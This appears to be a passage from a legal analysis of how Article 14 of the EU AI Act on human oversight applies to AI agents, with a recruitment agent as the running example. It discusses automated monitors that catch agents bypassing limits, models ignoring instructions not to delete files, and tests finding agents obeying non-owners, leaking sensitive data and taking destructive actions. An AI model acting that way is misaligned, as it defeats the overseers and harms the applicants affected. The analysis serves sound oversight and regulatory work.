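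The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) is less useful to a provider that cannot supply an ability the overseer needs. Proportionality compares a measure with the risk, and the risk tends to be highest where the agent acts fast and irreversibly. The provider might argue that an impossible requirement cannot be appropriate. Article 14(3) comes closest to supporting this argument, since it requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible". But it also provides for measures that the deployer carries out, such as running the agent in small batches, and Article 14(1) still requires effective oversight. If neither kind of measure makes effective oversight possible, the natural conclusion is that the provider may not sell the agent for that high-risk use.

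So the argument gives good reason to expect that some agents will fail Article 14, but it doesn't show that agents in general cannot meet it. Gardhouse and colleagues also observe that oversight can be costly and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. An agent that pauses between batches is worth less to an employer, but it may still be worth a good deal because it would do the reading, ranking and booking in far less time than a person.

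### When the agent's behaviour drifts

To recognise an anomaly, the overseer has to know what normal behaviour looks like, and an agent's normal behaviour can change after sale. Nannini and colleagues distinguish changes that a provider can foresee and test, such as choosing among documented tools, from learning that alters the model and from gradual, unplanned drift. If the recruitment agent remembers the recruiter's corrections, it might start to favour one university after she reinstates several of its graduates, even though it showed no such preference when the provider tested it.

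If the provider cannot trace such drift, it cannot tell whether an odd result is ordinary variation or a sign that the agent is no longer the system it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements, including Article 14. They describe this as the current legal position, but the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so their conclusion is better understood as a prediction.

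The conclusion covers only drift that the provider cannot trace. To make drift traceable, Nannini and colleagues propose regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the behaviour assessed before sale, and thresholds that trigger a new assessment. They acknowledge that developers do not yet have mature methods for evaluating agents, which makes the comparison difficult.

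Their other remedy is to enforce limits outside the model, because the model may ignore an instruction not to delete files. If the agent's job is to summarise emails, the software that connects it to the inbox should let it read messages but not send or delete them. Recital 73 of the Act supports this approach, calling where appropriate for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own.

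External limits also make the stop button more reliable. A separate program could control the recruitment agent's access to the mail server and cut it off when the recruiter presses stop, whatever the model does. But the agent needs permission to send rejections, and that permission covers unfair rejections as well as fair ones, so someone still has to notice if the agent starts rejecting candidates unfairly.

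### Do automated monitors count as human oversight?

When an agent takes two actions a second, only software can check every action. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI's process for its own research and internal use has more stages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, software passes possible problems to automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The Next Web (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert pause the agent's work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

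An automated monitor is compatible with oversight by natural persons. Article 14(1) calls for providers to supply "human-machine interface tools", and software that alerts a person to a problem is plausibly such a tool. The oversight then depends on what the person can do after the alert and whether the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Suppose a monitor detects the recruitment agent's mistake after one minute, and the agent takes 35 seconds to halt after a stop command. If the recruiter looks at the alert three minutes later and presses stop at once, the agent will have sent 550 emails by the time it halts. If the monitor triggers the halt itself, the agent will have sent 190. The recruiter still decides whether the agent may resume, so the automatic pause does not reduce her authority. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system, but it does not prohibit software from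 stopping it first.

However, a recruiter who relies on alerts sees only the problems the monitor is designed to detect. A monitor that detects hidden instructions in CVs may miss the agent's bias against candidates with career gaps. If most of the alarms are false, she may also start to click "resume" without checking, much as people do at approval gates. She therefore needs to know which problems the monitor cannot detect, have access to the underlying records, and be able to stop the agent even when there is no alarm.

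An arrangement would be much harder to defend if software found the problem, decided what to do and restarted the agent. A recruiter who reads a weekly summary of those decisions might satisfy AESIA's minimum of a human presence somewhere in the process, but she could not intervene in the agent's operation in time to help any of the applicants.

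## Can limits set in advance count as oversight, and who decides?

A recruiter who cannot read 900 letters or follow two emails a second can still set rules beforehand for what the agent may do, state when it must stop and ask her, and check the results after each round of hiring. This approach is called anticipatory oversight. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail and argue that it is compatible with Article 14.

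### How anticipatory oversight works

The person in charge, whom Baum and colleagues call the principal, starts by writing a "normative agenda" for the agent. It has four kinds of content, which for the recruitment agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** find the 100 applicants best suited to the job.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may book interviews but may not contact an applicant's current employer.
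- **Considerations:** a career gap is not in itself a reason to reject anyone.
- **Escalation triggers:** if the agent is rejecting people with career gaps noticeably more often than others, it must hold all rejections and call the recruiter.

The agent then plans and acts within the agenda. Afterwards the principal inspects the record for results she would not endorse and revises the agenda before the next run.

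Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already taken. But it turns away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal reveals the problem. When the research leader sees the pattern, she realises she had never told the agent how much supervision matters to her, and she tells it.

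The agenda therefore doesn't have to be complete at the start. Baum and colleagues want it to contain reasons as well as fixed rules, because a reason that holds in most cases can fail in a particular one. For example, recent experience usually counts in an applicant's favour, but a lack of it may mean little if the applicant is returning from parental leave.

This is also the part of the agenda an agent is most likely to get wrong. Software outside the model can enforce a ban on contacting employers, but weighing a career gap fairly depends on the model's judgement. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled ready-made ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from many other details, and screening a pile of CVs is more like the second task.

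### Does it fit the wording of Article 14?

Baum and colleagues set three conditions that the agent's software must meet, and match them to the abilities in Article 14(4):

| Condition | What the software must make possible | Matching ability |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability | Expressing the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not only as a closed list of rules | (c) interpret the output |
| Inspectability | Comparing the agent's whole course of action with the agenda, in a form a person can manage | (a) understand and monitor the system |
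| Modifiability | Revising the agenda so that changes take effect reliably and in time for the next inspection | (d) override or reverse the output, and (e) stop the system, both with the help of external safeguards |

Inspectability fits best because point (a) mentions "unexpected performance", which in an agent will often be a pattern across many actions, as with the students.

The other matches are looser. A clear agenda helps the recruiter interpret a rejection only if the agent followed it. Changing a rule protects later applicants, but it does not reverse a rejection already sent or stop the agent. Points (d) and (e) therefore depend mainly on the external safeguards, such as tripwires that hand control back to a person. Baum and colleagues accept this and present advance limits as a complement to live intervention rather than a replacement.

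They match nothing to point (b), which covers automation bias. This is a gap, because a recruiter can rely too much on a log, just as she can on a ranking. If the log gives a reason citing her own agenda for every rejection, she may well stop checking whether the reasons are true.

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", so someone who writes rules beforehand may seem to act too early. Baum and colleagues reply that using an agent has three phases: a person specifies the task, the agent acts, and a person inspects the outcome. All three happen after the provider has designed the system, so they belong to the period of use.

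The reply works for an agent that a deployer runs repeatedly. An employer that fills one vacancy a month is using the agent all year, so a recruiter who rewrites a rule in March does so while the system is in use. But her correction may come too late for people who applied in February. A bad rule can affect 900 applicants before she corrects it if she inspects the record after every vacancy, and 2,700 if she inspects it once a quarter. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, including the risks to those applicants. Inspection between runs can therefore satisfy the wording on timing without being effective, unless the escalation triggers bring the recruiter in before the letters go out.

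Recital 73 supports the same conclusion. It calls for both constraints that the system cannot override and a system that responds to human intervention, as *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the legal portal In Principle, explains.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classifies operational measures taken beforehand or in real time as "control" rather than oversight, so it would not count advance limits as oversight. This distinction is useful to engineers but doesn't decide the legal question, because Article 14(4)(e) treats a stop button as part of human oversight even though it is also a real-time operational measure.

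The EDPS (2025) accepts that oversight can take place before deployment. However, its working definition, written for automated decisions in general, requires at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, so limits set in advance do not meet it on their own.

### Oversight or theatre?

Written agendas and inspection records can look like human control even when nobody is exercising it. Baum and colleagues concede that their scheme could become "oversight theatre", which meets the regulator's formal requirements without changing what the agent does. They argue that articulability, inspectability and the principal's duty to answer for any harm make such theatre easier to recognise, but none of these can prevent it.

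Under their own definition of control, an agent "tracks" a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. An employer could check this by running the same 1,000 applications twice in a test environment, telling the agent first to ignore career gaps and then to count them heavily against people. If the two rankings are the same, the instruction had no effect. The inspection record is a cruder check. If a recruiter has inspected twelve rounds of hiring without changing any rules, either the rules were excellent or the recruiter wasn't really inspecting.

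The work also takes time, which Baum and colleagues insist the organisation treat as non-negotiable. An employer that bought the agent to save labour has the same reason to cut the time for inspection as it had to cut the time for approvals.

Baum and colleagues conclude that an agent should not be deployed until it can meet the conditions. They believe that today's agents do not meet them in any demanding sense. Their main evidence is the tests by Shapira and colleagues, which found eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including obeying people other than the owner, disclosing sensitive information and taking destructive actions on the system. This is good evidence about agents with wide access to email, files and tools, but weaker evidence about a hiring agent whose surrounding software permits only four functions.

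Their conclusion is moral. They expressly leave open whether deploying such an agent anyway would breach Article 14, because Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the answer will vary from case to case. Nannini and colleagues do draw a legal conclusion, but only about high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace.

The caution is justified, because an agent can fail the philosophical standard and still pass the legal one. Suppose the recruitment agent can follow only a closed list of rules, and a recruiter properly reads each rejection before it is sent. The agent would lack articulability, yet it is hard to see which requirement of Article 14 would be unmet.

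### Who has to carry out the oversight?

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer writes the agenda, but Article 14 binds the provider. Article 26 connects the two. Its first paragraph requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions, and its second requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

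Commentators disagree about whether the deployer must also implement the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Gardhouse and colleagues think it need not. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as "passive observation", plus suspending the system when a risk appears, and they doubt that the general duty to follow instructions clearly covers complex oversight arrangements. On their reading, if the provider of the recruitment agent specified an hour's delay and a sample check, the employer could lawfully skip both.

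AESIA takes the opposite view in one line of its guide, which says that the provider must supply the measures and "the deployer must implement them". Baum and colleagues suggest more tentatively that writing and revising the agenda "could" fall under Article 26.

The text favours AESIA. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures, so an employer that ignores those measures is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. That freedom would need little protection if the employer could leave the measures out.

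Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger argument where the provider's instructions are vague. An employer told only to "ensure appropriate human oversight" can comply by naming a competent recruiter and doing little else. If the instructions instead require somebody to read a tenth of the rejections before release and inspect the full record after each vacancy, the employer has a definite duty that an authority can check. The provider has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer version, because every specific measure makes the agent more expensive to use.

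The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* that a hospital using an AI device must ensure that its staff can exercise oversight effectively, not just name somebody to do it. The same reasoning would apply to an employer, which controls the recruiter's deadlines and workload.

An employer that writes detailed rules for an agent may also risk becoming its provider under Article 25, which happens if a deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues regard it as an open question whether writing an agenda could count as one. The Act's definition partly answers this, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. A provider can therefore reduce the uncertainty by assessing a range of permitted rules before sale. An employer that adjusts the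 rules on career gaps within that range should remain a deployer, but it may become a provider if it switches off the hold on rejections against the instructions.

### Does the overseer take the blame?

The Act places these duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter personally. But her name is in the log, and Melanie Fink warns that an overseer may take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. A related criticism in JOLT Digest, the online section of a Harvard law journal, is that laws such as the AI Act require a human to be present and to absorb the responsibility, without ensuring that the person is able to oversee anything. In its study on human oversight, which the AEPD also publishes, the EDPS tells organisations to ensure that oversight does not become a "fall back responsibility" when a system fails.

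Under anticipatory oversight, the recruiter might have to explain why she wrote a rule in the agenda, or why she failed to notice its effects, rather than why she clicked "approve" at an approval gate.

Baum and colleagues try to keep this fair by separating answerability from blame. They argue that the principal owes an explanation to the people her agent harms even if she did everything right, but is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the agent failed to follow it, the provider owes an explanation too. Each must then give a full account and cannot avoid doing so by pointing to the other.

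This works best for someone like the research leader, who chose to use the agent and sets its rules herself. A recruiter often does neither, since her employer may have bought the agent, dictated most of the agenda and fixed the time for inspection. Baum and colleagues acknowledge such constraints, and their account excludes cases in which the principal is an institution rather than a person. The typical deployers of high-risk systems are institutions, such as employers, banks and public authorities.

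Responsibility inside the deployer should therefore depend instead on who could have changed the outcome. The employer could have allowed more than ten minutes for 900 letters, and the provider could have produced a log that people can read. The recruiter deserves blame only if she had the time, information and authority to act but did not act.

### Who will settle what Article 14 means?

The provider that sells the recruitment agent will usually be the first to judge whether people can effectively oversee it. The Act does not require official approval before a high-risk system goes on sale, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it calls for an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

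It will probably base that judgement on a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still preparing. The drafters originally put human oversight, logging and transparency together in prEN 18229-1, and some guidance still refers to that number for oversight. However, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1 that went out for comment in May, covers only logging. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

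The table of contents published by DIN shows that the drafters considered speed, with one clause on "reaction timeframe" and another on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Limits set in advance have no category of their own. A provider could probably present escalation triggers as alert-triggered intervention and inspection of the record as retrospective review, but it would have more trouble presenting the rules by themselves as an oversight measure.

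The draft's part on deployers' measures also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk", which suggests that a provider will not be able to leave all remaining risk to its customers. But BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* states that the standard is mainly for companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so employers will get less direct help from it. VDE, a German engineering association, does expect the standard to cover what the instructions for use must contain, including organisational measures and the competence that overseers need. That would help reduce the vagueness that weakens Article 26.

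Gardhouse and colleagues note that industry supplies most of the members of the responsible committee, while civil-society groups often lack the money to take part. The first edition of the standard could also keep a weakness that commenters have already pointed out, if CEN and CENELEC use the exceptional procedure they announced in October 2025 for the delayed AI standards. It lets them skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version if the outcome of the public enquiry is positive (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

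A provider that follows the finished standard gains a presumption of conformity only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can rebut it. If standardisation fails, the European Commission can issue common specifications instead.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, separate from its draft on classification, but they do not appear to have been published yet. It is consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete under Article 27 before they use an Annex III system. Uuk reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027. Because the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, public bodies and some banks and insurers will have to put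 their arrangements in writing. A private employer recruiting for itself will usually not have to complete one.

AESIA's guide is an early sign of how a national authority might read Article 14, although it does not cover agents and is not binding. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It is wary of reviewing actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, an official examines the families' applications one by one. An authority that followed this approach would expect the recruiter to read all 900 rejections and would treat an agenda as a supplement to that review.

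That recommendation is hard to reconcile with AESIA's own remark that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The Digital Omnibus has now become law, and AESIA planned to revise the guide once that happened, so it may still resolve the tension.

The Commission's advisers also want more oversight for agents of this kind, but they don't say what form it should take. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), a joint statement issued on 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group call for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They would let lower-risk applications proceed faster. An agent that rejects job applicants on its own arguably meets all three descriptions of a deployment needing stronger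 oversight. The statement is policy advice, not an interpretation of Article 14.

Civil-society groups are interested in agents but have said less about Article 14 than one might expect. Gardhouse and Oueslati, two of the three critics who call Article 14's assumptions naive, work at The Future Society, a non-profit, but wrote their article under their own names. The Future Society's open letter to EU leaders in November, with CeSIA and Pour Demain, concerns the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Law firms such as Hogan Lovells and DLA Piper have concentrated on which agents are high-risk and who counts as their provider.

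From December 2027, national market surveillance authorities will be able to test these readings on real systems. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents may complicate the division of work between these authorities and the Commission's AI Office, because one product can combine a general-purpose model with a high-risk use. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, but it will normally have to wait until a national court refers a question. A ruling on an agent is therefore unlikely before 2029, and by then most providers will have designed their products around the standard.
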